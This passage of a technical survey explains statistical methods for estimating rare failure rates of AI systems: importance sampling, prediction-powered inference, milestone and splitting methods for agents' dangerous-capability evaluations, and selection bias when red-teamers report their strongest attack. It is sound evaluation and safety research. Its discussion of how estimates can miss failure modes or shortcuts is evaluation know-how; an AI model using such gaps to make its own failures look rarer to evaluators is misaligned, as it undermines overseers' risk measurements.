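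| Sampling rule | Share of trials on hard inputs | Variance, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, P(x) | 10% | 1.00 |
| Square-root rule, P(x)√f(x) | 53% | 0.33 |
| Proportional to failures, P(x)f(x) | 92% | 1.00 |

Sampling in proportion to the failure probability is no better here than ordinary sampling. It leaves so few trials for easy inputs that a failure on one of them gets a weight of about 11, a hundred times the weight of a failure on a hard input. The variance is exactly the same as in ordinary sampling whenever every input has some chance of failing. Proportional sampling matches the best test distribution only if f(x) has the same value for every input that can fail. If that value is 1, the best test distribution draws only failures and the variance is zero, but the evaluator would need to know in advance which inputs fail.

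### A predictor learned from weaker agents

In practice the evaluator doesn't know f(x) and has to predict it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this for two kinds of simulated agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a racing car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid figure standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell. A trial was one episode, and the input was the track or the pose.

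The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, which is far too rarely to train a predictor on the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker. This works if weaker agents fail in situations similar to those in which the finished agent fails. Multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change the sampling distribution, so the predictor doesn't need to get the finished agent's overall failure rate right.

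To choose each trial, the evaluator draws a situation from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. The agent runs only on the situations kept. A failure scores one divided by that square root, and a success scores zero. The evaluator then multiplies the average score by the average square root over a large, separate sample from the ordinary distribution. This second average requires no runs of the agent, and using a separate sample keeps the estimate unbiased.

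Uesato and colleagues judged an estimate by whether it fell between p/3 and 3p, the criterion used earlier for searches that stop at the first failure. They counted how many trials each method needed to meet this criterion in 95% of evaluations.

| Agent | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | about 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

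The figures for ordinary sampling follow from the expected number of failures. With 4.8 expected failures, the chance of seeing fewer than two is about 5%, and a single failure gives an estimate below p/3. The evaluator therefore needs about 4.8/p trials, or roughly 520,000 for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes. In small evaluations, running more trials can increase the chance of missing the range. One observed failure is enough to meet the criterion when slightly fewer than three are expected, but not when slightly more than three are expected, so the chance of missing the range jumps from about 5% to 20% at that point.

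Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to search for a single failure, each time running the situation with the highest predicted risk in a large random batch. For the median humanoid agent, the search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Finding one failure is easier than estimating a rate, because a search can succeed by exploiting one weakness, while an estimate has to account for all of them.

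Because of the weights, their approach estimates the ordinary failure rate, even though they call it adversarial. To estimate an adversarial failure rate, an evaluator must use the attacker's distribution as P(x).

### An unbiased estimate that is usually half the truth

Suppose a system has two failure modes, each of which occurs in ordinary use with probability 0.0005 and always causes a failure, so the failure rate is 0.001. The predictor detects the first mode but not the second. The test distribution draws the second mode once in 10,000 trials and the first mode in all the others.

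The weight is about 0.0005 for a failure of the first mode and 0.0005/0.0001 = 5 for one of the second. In 99% of 100-trial evaluations, the second mode never comes up and the estimate is 0.0005, half the truth. If it comes up once, the estimate is

(99 × 0.0005 + 5)/100 ≈ 0.0505,

about fifty times too high. The rare overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates, so the estimator is unbiased. An evaluator with one result will nearly always have the low estimate, and nothing in the data reveals the problem. All 100 trials failed and all have the same weight, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

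The estimator is also consistent, but it converges slowly. The evaluator needs about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the second mode, compared with about 6,000 with ordinary sampling.

Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor gives some failures too low a probability, the estimate has a high variance and will often be too low when trials are few. But they argue that their results show good coverage of the possible failures, because badly undersampled failures would have made the variance extremely large.

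The factor-of-three criterion is weak evidence for that. In the example above, 0.0005 is within a factor of three of the truth, so the estimator meets the criterion 99% of the time while missing half of the risk. A method could leave out almost two thirds of the failure rate and still pass. Uesato and colleagues also report that importance sampling did better when they used a narrower range. This is stronger evidence, because an estimator that usually missed half the risk would usually fail a criterion narrower than a factor of two.

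They give two further reasons for less concern. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the failure probability, and the humanoid predictor gives higher probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. Neither tendency helps predict a failure that occurs only in the stronger agent and in situations similar to the training data.

### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to draw some trials from the original distribution. If the evaluator draws a share a of the trials from P(x) and the rest from Q(x), the test distribution is

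(1 − a)Q(x) + aP(x).

No weight can now exceed 1/a, and the variance can't be much more than 1/a times that of ordinary sampling. Mixing also guarantees the condition for unbiasedness, which matters most if Q(x) gives a failure mode no probability at all. In that case, mixing would make the estimate in the example unbiased and consistent, when it would otherwise converge to 0.0005 instead of the true failure rate.

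Mixing doesn't make a small evaluation much more likely to find the second mode, as these values for 100 trials show.

| Share from the original distribution | Evaluations that miss the second mode | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 5.0p |
| 10% | 98.6% | 4.2p |
| 50% | 97.0% | 2.9p |
| 100% (ordinary sampling) | 95.1% | 3.2p |

Even ordinary sampling misses the second mode in 95% of evaluations. Mixing protects the evaluator from doing much worse than ordinary sampling, but it can't reveal failures that neither distribution is likely to draw.

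Self-normalised weights are a second option. The evaluator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trials:

Σ W(xᵢ)Xᵢ / Σ W(xᵢ).

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to a constant. It is biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, but the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It is consistent only if the test can also draw the harmless inputs, since they contribute to the denominator. In the two-mode example the test draws only failures, so the self-normalised estimate is 100% every time. If 10% of the trials come from the original distribution, the estimate averages about 13% too high after 100 trials. It also still misses the second mode just as often, which is the main problem.

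Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a third fix, running ordinary sampling and importance sampling side by side. If ordinary sampling finds several failures, the evaluator reports the failure rate it observed. Otherwise, the evaluator reports the importance-sampling estimate. This takes at most twice as many trials as ordinary sampling alone.

The combined rule is biased even though both of its parts are unbiased, because the evaluator uses the observed rate only when it is relatively high. If "several" means three, the relative bias is close to the probability that ordinary sampling finds exactly two failures, which is never more than about 27% and approaches zero as the number of trials grows. The rule is consistent because ordinary sampling eventually finds three failures whenever p is above zero. This holds even if the test distribution leaves out a failure mode, whereas importance sampling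 alone would then be inconsistent. In the two-mode example, the evaluator would use the observed rate more than 99% of the time with 10,000 ordinary trials, but with 100 would almost always fall back on the estimate that is half the true rate. Protection against a missed failure mode seems worth a modest upward bias, but it begins only when there are enough trials for ordinary sampling to work by itself.

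### Rare wrong answers from language models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to language models that rarely make mistakes on school mathematics. They wrote nine problem templates with blanks for names and numbers, and each template gave about 100,000 problems. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each trial, a model answered one problem several times, and the trial counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

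The failures clustered strongly. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues exploited this clustering with the cross-entropy method, which learns a sampling distribution in rounds. The first round draws every value for each blank equally often. After each round, the method makes the values that appeared in failed problems more likely to be drawn. After ten rounds, they mixed 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution into the learned one and computed the importance-sampling estimate.

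The gain is the number of trials that ordinary sampling needs for a 99% interval of a given width, divided by the number that the predictor-based method needs. Gains ranged from 0.95, slightly worse than ordinary sampling, to 156. The following results are for a 10% mixture.

| Model and template | Answers per vote | Estimated failure rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, template 4 | 16 | 2.59% | 1.0 |
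| Gemini, template 6 | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 |
| Gemini, template 6 | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 |
| Gemini, template 6 | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| Qwen, template 0 | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, template 0 | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
| gpt-oss, template 0 | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 |

Kim and colleagues link large gains to rare failures, but the last row has the lowest failure rate and only a modest gain. How concentrated the failures are seems to matter more. Larger votes remove occasional slips and leave the problems that a model gets wrong almost every time. The square-root rule suggests another reason larger votes help. The cross-entropy method approximates a distribution proportional to P(x)f(x), which Kim and colleagues say gives the smallest variance. That is true if the model always or never fails on each problem, and larger votes bring it closer to this. When failures are less consistent, a different distribution gives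 the smallest variance.

The gains are probably larger than an evaluator would get on a new system. Kim and colleagues counted a result only if 98% to 100% of the intervals from 100 repeated evaluations contained the true rate. They also used the most efficient number of learning trials for each comparison. They could do this because they had stored many answers to every problem and could resample them to compute the true rate. An evaluator with one result can't check how often the intervals contain the true rate, and an undersampled failure mode would make the interval too narrow.

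The method also can't update its distribution after a round with no failures. Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for this reason and learned from weaker agents instead. The "five nines" in the title refers to 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 0.001%. At that rate, the largest first round, which had 100,000 trials, would produce one failure on average. The lowest nonzero rate that Kim and colleagues estimated was 0.017%, seventeen times the five-nines rate.

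Where they saw no failures, they report an upper bound of 0.00053%, which treats a million resampled trials as independent. Qwen had only 16 stored answers for each of about 100,000 problems. Without reusing answers, that is enough for only one vote of 16 per problem, or about 100,000 trials. With that many trials, the same formula gives 0.0053%.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

The methods so far choose which inputs to test. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail on some runs of a prompt and not on others. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the parameters of a copy of the model until the failure becomes common. They then sample outputs from the copy and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is a product with one factor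 per token, so small differences between the two models' token probabilities can build up into very large or very small weights.

The failure gives almost no guidance for training the copy because at first it never occurs, so Yang and colleagues train on a substitute signal that increases as failure becomes more likely. If the failure is that a particular word appears, the signal is the average log-probability of that word at each step. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the training procedure strengthens this penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

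Their formula for the variance separates two sources of error:

(p²/n)[(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the copy's outputs that contain the failure, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the original model's. Training raises r, but it can also raise D by favouring the failures that are easiest to produce. In the earlier two-mode example, every trial fails, so r is 1 and the first term is zero, but D is about 2,500.

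Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a given word in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The researchers could check such small probabilities because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Adding up a word's probability at each step until it appears gives an unbiased estimate from every output, even one where the word never appears.

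The requirement was that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true failure rate, p. Ordinary sampling needs about 3/p trials to meet it, which is enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The results in the table are for GPT-2 Small. The first two rows give averages over ten events, and the last two give the rarest single event of each kind.

| Event | Trials, ordinary sampling | Trials, modified copy | Reduction in computing cost, training included |
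|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One word in 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three words in a set order | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

Training the copy for a single-word event takes 38,400 outputs, so the method is worth using only for rare events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The smaller gains for words in any order suggest that the method works less well when a failure can happen in many ways, because the copy has to cover all of them.

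Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the observed weights whether the copy has missed some kind of failure. In the two-mode example, the effective sample size, which they use to adjust the penalty, would be perfect in 99% of evaluations because all the observed weights are equal. They found a related problem with mean squared error. For one word with a probability of about one in ten billion, the estimates were widely scattered and tended to be too low, yet that word showed the largest improvement in relative mean squared error over ordinary sampling. An underestimate can add at most 1 to that measure, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. They therefore measured error in powers of ten and counted an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

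All of these tests used events with a convenient training signal. For a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, someone would have to invent a signal that covers every important route to the deletion. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and accepting many harmless outputs as a result. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. (Other methods work from a model's internal activations, as a later section explains.)

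### Correcting a predictor's average with real trials

An evaluator can also use a predictor without changing which trials to run. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, described earlier as a way to correct a judge's scores with human labels. The predictor can also predict from the input alone whether the system will fail.

Suppose the evaluator runs the system on L random inputs, records the outcomes Xⱼ, and has predictions g(xⱼ) for these and for U further inputs. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it, the estimate is

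(λ/U) Σ g(xⱼ) + (1/L) Σ [Xⱼ − λg(xⱼ)],

where the first sum runs over the U inputs without a trial and the second over the L inputs with one. The number λ controls how much the evaluator relies on the predictor.

For example, a predictor gives an average failure probability of 3.0% on 10,000 inputs. The evaluator runs the system on 200 others and sees eight failures, or 4.0%, while the predictor's average for these 200 is 2.5%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

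3.0% + (4.0% − 2.5%) = 4.5%.

The 200 inputs appear to have been slightly easier than average, so the estimate is higher than the observed rate. When λ = 0, the predictor has no influence and the estimate is 4.0%.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the predictor is, because the predictor's average is added once and subtracted once, and the two terms cancel in expectation. It is also consistent as both L and U grow. As with the corrected judge rates, the error from the limited number of real trials remains if only U grows, and the estimate can be negative.

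A useless predictor adds noise when λ = 1, but with a suitable λ the variance is no larger than with the real trials alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ automatically. Choosing λ from the same trials used for the estimate generally introduces some bias, which shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows. Training the predictor on those trials causes a more serious problem, because the predictor will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a method for this case that gives more precise results than setting aside part of the data for training.

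How many real trials the evaluator saves depends on how well the predictions match the outcomes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many real trials to run, which reduce to the ordinary ones if the predictions are uninformative. For rare failures, the saving can be small even with a perfect predictor. In the example at the start of this section, the system fails 10% of the time on 1% of inputs. Prediction-powered inference with a predictor that gave these probabilities exactly would reduce the variance by only about 10%, because the predictions don't show which risky trials will fail. Importance sampling with the same predictor would put every trial on a risky input and make the variance about 111 times smaller.

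Prediction-powered inference is less vulnerable to a bad predictor, because the real trials still come from the ordinary distribution. Suppose the predictor in the two-mode example predicts the first mode perfectly and gives the second a probability of zero. With 100 real trials and a very large number of predictions, the estimate is half the true failure rate in 95% of evaluations. If the second mode occurs once in the real trials, the estimate is about ten times too high, compared with fifty times in importance sampling.

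## Multiplying the rates of successive stages

Some outcomes are rare because they take several steps. Suppose an agent passes the first half of a dangerous task once in 20 trials, and the second half once in 20 trials that start with the first half already done. It then completes the whole task about once in 400 runs. An evaluator can measure the two rates separately and multiply them, without seeing the agent complete the task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this approach for AI agents as the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

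Completing the task is the outcome the evaluator worries about, so p is now the probability that a complete run achieves it. For a task with m stages, let pᵢ be the probability that the agent passes stage i after passing all the earlier ones. If every route to completion goes through the stages in order,

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ.

The estimate is the product of the observed stage rates. If these are unbiased and independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so the estimate is unbiased for p. The plug-in estimate of p² is biased because both of its factors come from the same trials. The product is also consistent if the number of trials grows at every stage.

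### Two stages at 1 in 20

With 100 trials of each stage in the example, each observed rate has mean a = 0.05 and variance v = 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475. The variance of the product is

2a²v + v² ≈ 0.0000026.

For 100 complete runs the variance is 0.0025 × 0.9975/100 ≈ 0.0000249, which is 9.6 times as large.

| | 100 complete runs | 100 trials of each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.25% | 0.25% |
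| Standard deviation, percentage points | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Evaluations with an estimate of zero | 78% | 1% |
| Evaluations within a factor of three of p | none | 86% |

About 95 of the 100 complete runs fail in the first stage, so they give no information about the second. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product of the stage estimates never has a larger variance than the estimate from the same number of complete runs. The paper's formula omits the v² term, and this omission would make the reduction in variance 10.5-fold here, but the conclusion also holds with the term included.

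The comparison somewhat overstates the staged method's advantage. If the evaluator can stop a complete run as soon as it fails the first stage, 100 complete runs take about as long as 105 stage trials, while the staged method takes 200. For the same number of stage trials, the variance is about five times lower. Dividing the task into more stages gives diminishing returns. With 100 trials at each stage, the variance is 27 times lower than with 100 complete runs for four equally hard stages, 43 times lower for eight, and 53 times lower for sixteen.

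### Routes that skip a stage

Suppose that in another 1% of runs the agent finds a shortcut that avoids the first stage. The true rate is then 1.25%, but the product still converges to 0.25%, a fifth of the true rate. Increasing the trials per stage from 100 to 10,000 cuts the product's standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.015 percentage points, which makes the interval about ten times narrower but leaves it centered near 0.25%.

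The estimate from complete runs includes completions by the shortcut and remains unbiased. With 100 runs, its root-mean-square error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the product. Above about 120 runs, its error is smaller than the product's, which never falls below one point. The product also errs in the dangerous direction, underestimating p because it counts only completions by the planned route. It therefore estimates a lower limit for p, and its upper confidence bound is not an upper bound on p.

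Højmark and colleagues measured the size of this problem on ten tasks with two to eight stages each, such as editing scripts and solving puzzles spread over several folders. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, they ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times. They graded the complete runs once strictly, requiring the correct value at every stage in order, and once on the final answer alone. Five of the tasks show the range of results.

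| Task | Product of stage rates (upper limit) | Complete runs, every stage required | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling numbers | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
| Folder puzzles | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Freon quantities | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Script editing | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |

Under strict grading, nine of the ten measured rates fell inside the 97.5% intervals around the products. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten were above their intervals. Two of those seven were above by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but the final-answer rate was higher than the product on all ten tasks. The models had reached answers by routes that the stages excluded. In one task, a model worked in marathons per hour where the stages expected kilometres per hour.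 In another, a sub-question had only 12 possible answers, so a model could guess it after failing the earlier stages.

The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the gap could well be larger for open-ended work such as debugging a large program. The experiment is less informative about rare outcomes, because only one of the ten tasks had a completion rate below 20%, and that was the task where the product failed even under strict grading.

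### Where each stage starts

To run trials of the second stage, the evaluator needs a completed first stage to start from. Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. The observed rate then estimates how often the agent passes the second stage from the human solution it was given. Even with many trials, that rate is too high if the human work is better than what the agent would have produced, and too low if the agent has trouble continuing someone else's work.

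Højmark and colleagues instead started each trial from a randomly chosen success of the previous stage. This makes the stage estimates dependent, but their product is still unbiased. Suppose K₁ of n first-stage trials succeed, and the agent would pass the second stage from the i-th success with probability hᵢ. Given these successes, the product averages

(K₁/n) × (average of the hᵢ) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.

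Each first-stage trial contributes its chance of leading to completion, or zero if it failed, and the average contribution is p.

A single estimate can be far off when it starts from few successes. In the script-editing task, seven of 100 trials passed the first stage, all with poor solutions, and the agent rarely got further when it started from them. The product of the stage rates was 0.1%, compared with a success rate of 1% in complete runs. Rerunning the second stage from a human-written solution raised the product to 4.3%. The interval for the first product, which ended at 0.3%, was too narrow because it treated the seven starting points as if they represented all the agent's possible first-stage successes. However, the 1% came from one success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success 26% of the time, so the interval's failure to include 1% is weak evidence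 against the method.

Prepared starting points can also hide a common cause. Suppose that in 5% of runs something makes the agent pass both stages, and in the other 95% it passes neither, so the true completion rate is 5%. If the cause occurs independently in each trial from a prepared start, each stage has a rate of 5% and the product is 0.25%. Starting from the agent's own successes avoids this error, provided the saved state preserves the cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show why it isn't enough for stage rates measured in testing to be right on average. To bound the risk, they must be at least as high as the agent's rates after every possible history in deployment, which testing from prepared states doesn't check.

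### Forty trials without a success

The assumption matters most when no stage has produced a success. In a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten trials at every stage. Forty complete runs without a success would give a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8% on p. With ten failures at each of four stages whose rates multiply, the bound is instead 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Phuong and colleagues' Bayesian calculation gave an upper limit of just under 1 in 2,700, or 0.037%. Nearly all of the difference between that limit and 8.8% comes from the assumption about how the stages combine.

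If an agent can retry, its chance of completion also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues computed how many attempts an agent can make, given the same forty failures, before the bound on that chance exceeds 1%, counting each try at one stage as an attempt. An agent that has to start again after every failure can make 185 attempts, but one that keeps all its progress can make only 10, because it needs one success at each stage rather than four in a row.

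For stages that an agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. The agent proposes several next steps, and an expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first useful one. If this is the i-th on the list, they multiply the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues point out that this amounts to importance sampling with the wrong weights, since the factor is at most 1/2 even when almost every proposal would work. On the number-doubling task, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2.

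### Adaptive multilevel splitting

The milestone method resembles a family of algorithms that physicists and engineers use for rare events. One of these, adaptive multilevel splitting, chooses the stages itself as the runs come in. The evaluator supplies a score that measures how close an unfinished run is to the outcome of interest, and a top level that every run with that outcome must exceed.

1. Start n runs, let them finish, and record the highest score each one reached.
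2. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of these highest scores.
3. Discard every run that never got above the threshold.
4. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor first exceeded the threshold.
5. Continue each copy from there with fresh randomness, so that it can end differently from the original.
6. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of runs that survived.

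Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the threshold exceeds the top level. The algorithm then multiplies the running estimate by the share of current runs that ended in failure. Suppose the algorithm replaces the lower half of 20 runs in each of eight rounds, and 12 of the final 20 runs end in failure. The estimate is 0.5⁸ × 12/20, or 0.23%, from 20 full runs and 80 partial ones.

Objects that don't unfold over time can't be resumed, so the algorithm instead makes small random changes to each copy that keep its score above the threshold. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) uses this variant for rare events in statistical models of cause and effect.

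*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that the version with resumed runs is unbiased for any n, any k and any score that meets the condition on the top level. The result requires that a resumed run have the same probabilities as an original run that reached the same state, and that the algorithm be certain to end. Averaging over independent repetitions of the whole algorithm then gives a consistent estimate.

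The condition on the top level accounts for shortcuts, because a run that reaches the outcome by any route gets a top score. An evaluator can apply the same idea to fixed milestones by letting first-stage trials run to the end and counting a completed task as passing every stage. In the shortcut example with 100 first-stage trials, the estimate is around 0.25% if no trial finds the shortcut, 1.25% if one does and 2.25% if two do. Over repeated evaluations the estimates average out to the true rate, but in 37% of evaluations no trial finds the shortcut.

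A score such as the number of stages passed takes only a few values, so many runs will tie at the threshold, and the algorithm has to discard all the tied runs. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that always discarded exactly one run per round. Its estimate was 0.017% when the true probability was 0.036%, and about 86 times too low when the true probability was 1.2 in ten billion. If all the runs tie, the algorithm discards them all and the estimate is zero. An evaluator who threw away these zeros and started again would overestimate the probability on average.

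### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

The choice of score doesn't affect the average estimate, but it can make nearly every individual estimate wrong. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that could reach its target by an upper or a lower route, with a total probability of about 1.7 in a billion, roughly 70% of it from the upper route. When they used the particle's horizontal position as the score, almost all repetitions of the algorithm found only the lower route, and their estimates averaged about a third of the true probability. Fewer than one in 1,000 found only the upper route, and their estimates averaged more than 1,000 times the true value. When the score was instead the distance from the starting point, the repetitions divided about evenly between the two routes, and the estimates varied much less.

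The usual standard error doesn't reveal the problem, just as it doesn't in importance sampling when the predictor overlooks a failure mode. Bréhier and colleagues recommend trying several scores and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. In their hardest case, six million repetitions were not enough. Few evaluators could run even a hundred repetitions with an AI agent, but if the estimates from two scores disagreed, they would at least know that one was too low.

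Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to language models, though *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related method that Højmark and colleagues had suggested for agents. The method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. It samples only from the original model, so researchers don't need to train a modified copy. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead.

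Resuming a language model is easy, because the text so far determines the probabilities of everything that follows. An agent's state also includes its files, its running programs and any changes it has made to other systems. If a copy resumes without some of these, its possible outcomes no longer have the same probabilities as the original run's, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

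## The failure rate of the strongest attack found

Red-teamers often try several attacks and report the one that worked best. Suppose they try ten attacks 20 times each, and every attack truly succeeds 10% of the time. The highest of the ten observed rates averages about 21%. Each observed rate is unbiased on its own, but the red-teamers pick the highest after seeing the results, and that attack has usually succeeded more often than its true rate by chance.

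The "failure rate" that they report after such a search could refer to any of these estimands:

- The average rate is the mean of the true failure rates of all the attacks in the set. An attacker who picked one of them at random would succeed this often.
- The selected attack's rate is the true failure rate of the attack with the highest observed rate. It depends on the data, because another evaluation might select another attack.
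- The best attack's rate is the highest true rate in the set, whether or not the evaluator selected that attack.

In the example all three are 10%, so the extra 11 percentage points come entirely from selection.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

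More trials per attack reduce the overestimate. With 200 trials of each of the ten attacks, the highest observed rate averages 13.4%, and with 2,000 it averages 11.0%. The highest observed rate is therefore a consistent estimator of the best attack's rate. Testing more attacks increases the overestimate. With 100 attacks and 20 trials each, the highest observed rate averages 30%, and it would approach 100% if the evaluator kept adding attacks with 20 trials each.

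The size of the overestimate also depends on the estimand. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and estimates that had a standard deviation of 1. For options one standard deviation apart, they first reported an average disappointment of 0.22. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised it to 0.54 and attributed the original figure to an error in their simulation. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option by 0.22 and the true value of the selected option by 0.54. These differ because the best option had the highest estimate only 73% of the time.

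An overestimated failure rate distorts comparisons, even though it errs on the side of caution. If a developer changes the system in response to the 21% result and runs the same attack again, the new rate will average 10% even if the change did nothing. Selection can also make a system look safer than it is. If a developer tests ten versions of a system 20 times each, and each has a true failure rate of 10%, the lowest observed rate averages 1.4%.

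Choosing the attack with the highest observed failure rate favours attacks with fewer trials, because their observed rates are noisier. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, makes this point about choosing between plans when some value estimates are noisier than others. If red-teamers try ten attacks 200 times each and another ten 20 times each, and all 20 attacks have a true failure rate of 10%, one of the less-tested attacks will have the highest observed rate about 95% of the time.

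### Retesting the selected attack

The simplest remedy is to run the selected attack again and report only the new trials. The new trials played no part in the selection, so their observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the selected attack's true rate. The evaluator has to report the retest whatever the result. Retesting the three leading attacks and reporting the highest of the new rates would bring back the upward bias on a smaller scale.

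Retesting uses trials that could have gone into the search. Suppose one of the ten attacks succeeds 30% of the time, the other nine succeed 10% of the time, and the evaluator can run 200 trials in total. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error of the estimate for the selected attack.

| Search trials per attack | Retest trials | Chance of selecting the strongest attack | Average true rate of the selected attack | Typical error, percentage points |
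|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 41% | 18.2% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 58% | 21.5% | 4.0 |
| 15 | 50 | 69% | 23.8% | 5.9 |
| 20 | none | 78% | 25.5% | 10.8 |

In the last row the evaluator does no retest and reports the highest rate from the search, which averages 31.3%. A longer search finds stronger attacks, while a longer retest measures the selected attack more precisely. An even split is a reasonable compromise here because it reduces the typical error from 10.8 to 4.0 points, while the selected attack is only four points weaker on average.

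With an even split, the evaluator has 110 trials of the selected attack, ten from the search and 100 from the retest. Pooling them gives an estimate 1.2 points too high on average, with a typical error still about 4.0 points. The evaluator therefore loses almost no accuracy by discarding the search data. The pooled estimate is consistent as trials per attack increase, but it is biased in a small evaluation, unlike the estimate from the retest alone.

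### Shrinking the rates toward their mean

An evaluator who can't run more trials can adjust the observed rates instead. The usual adjustment moves each observed rate r toward the mean m of all the attacks:

shrunk rate = m + B(r − m), where B = V/(V + N).

V is the variance of the true rates across attacks, and N is the variance that chance adds to each observed rate. If all ten attacks have the same true rate, V is zero and every estimate becomes the common mean of 10%, which is correct. The evaluator has to estimate both variances from the data, and with only ten attacks those estimates are rough.

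Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment of this kind. If the assumed distribution of true rates is correct, selection needs no further correction, because the adjusted rate is already the average true rate of attacks with that record. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes two remedies for a related problem with decision trees. One is hierarchical Bayes, which estimates both the true values and their distribution. The other is the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to see how large the overestimate tends to be. The post also points out that the selection itself may be sensible, so the attack with the highest observed rate can still be the best one to investigate, even though that rate is too high.

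The assumed distribution matters most when one attack is much stronger than the rest. If one attack has a true rate of 30%, nine have true rates of 10%, and each is tried 20 times, the mean is 12%, V is 0.0036 and N averages 0.0051, so B is 0.41. Shrinkage lowers the highest observed rate from an average of 31.3% to 20.0%, but the selected attack's true rate averages 25.5%, so an overestimate becomes an underestimate of about the same size. The adjustment wrongly assumes that the strong attack is similar to the others, and so attributes too much of its high observed rate to luck.

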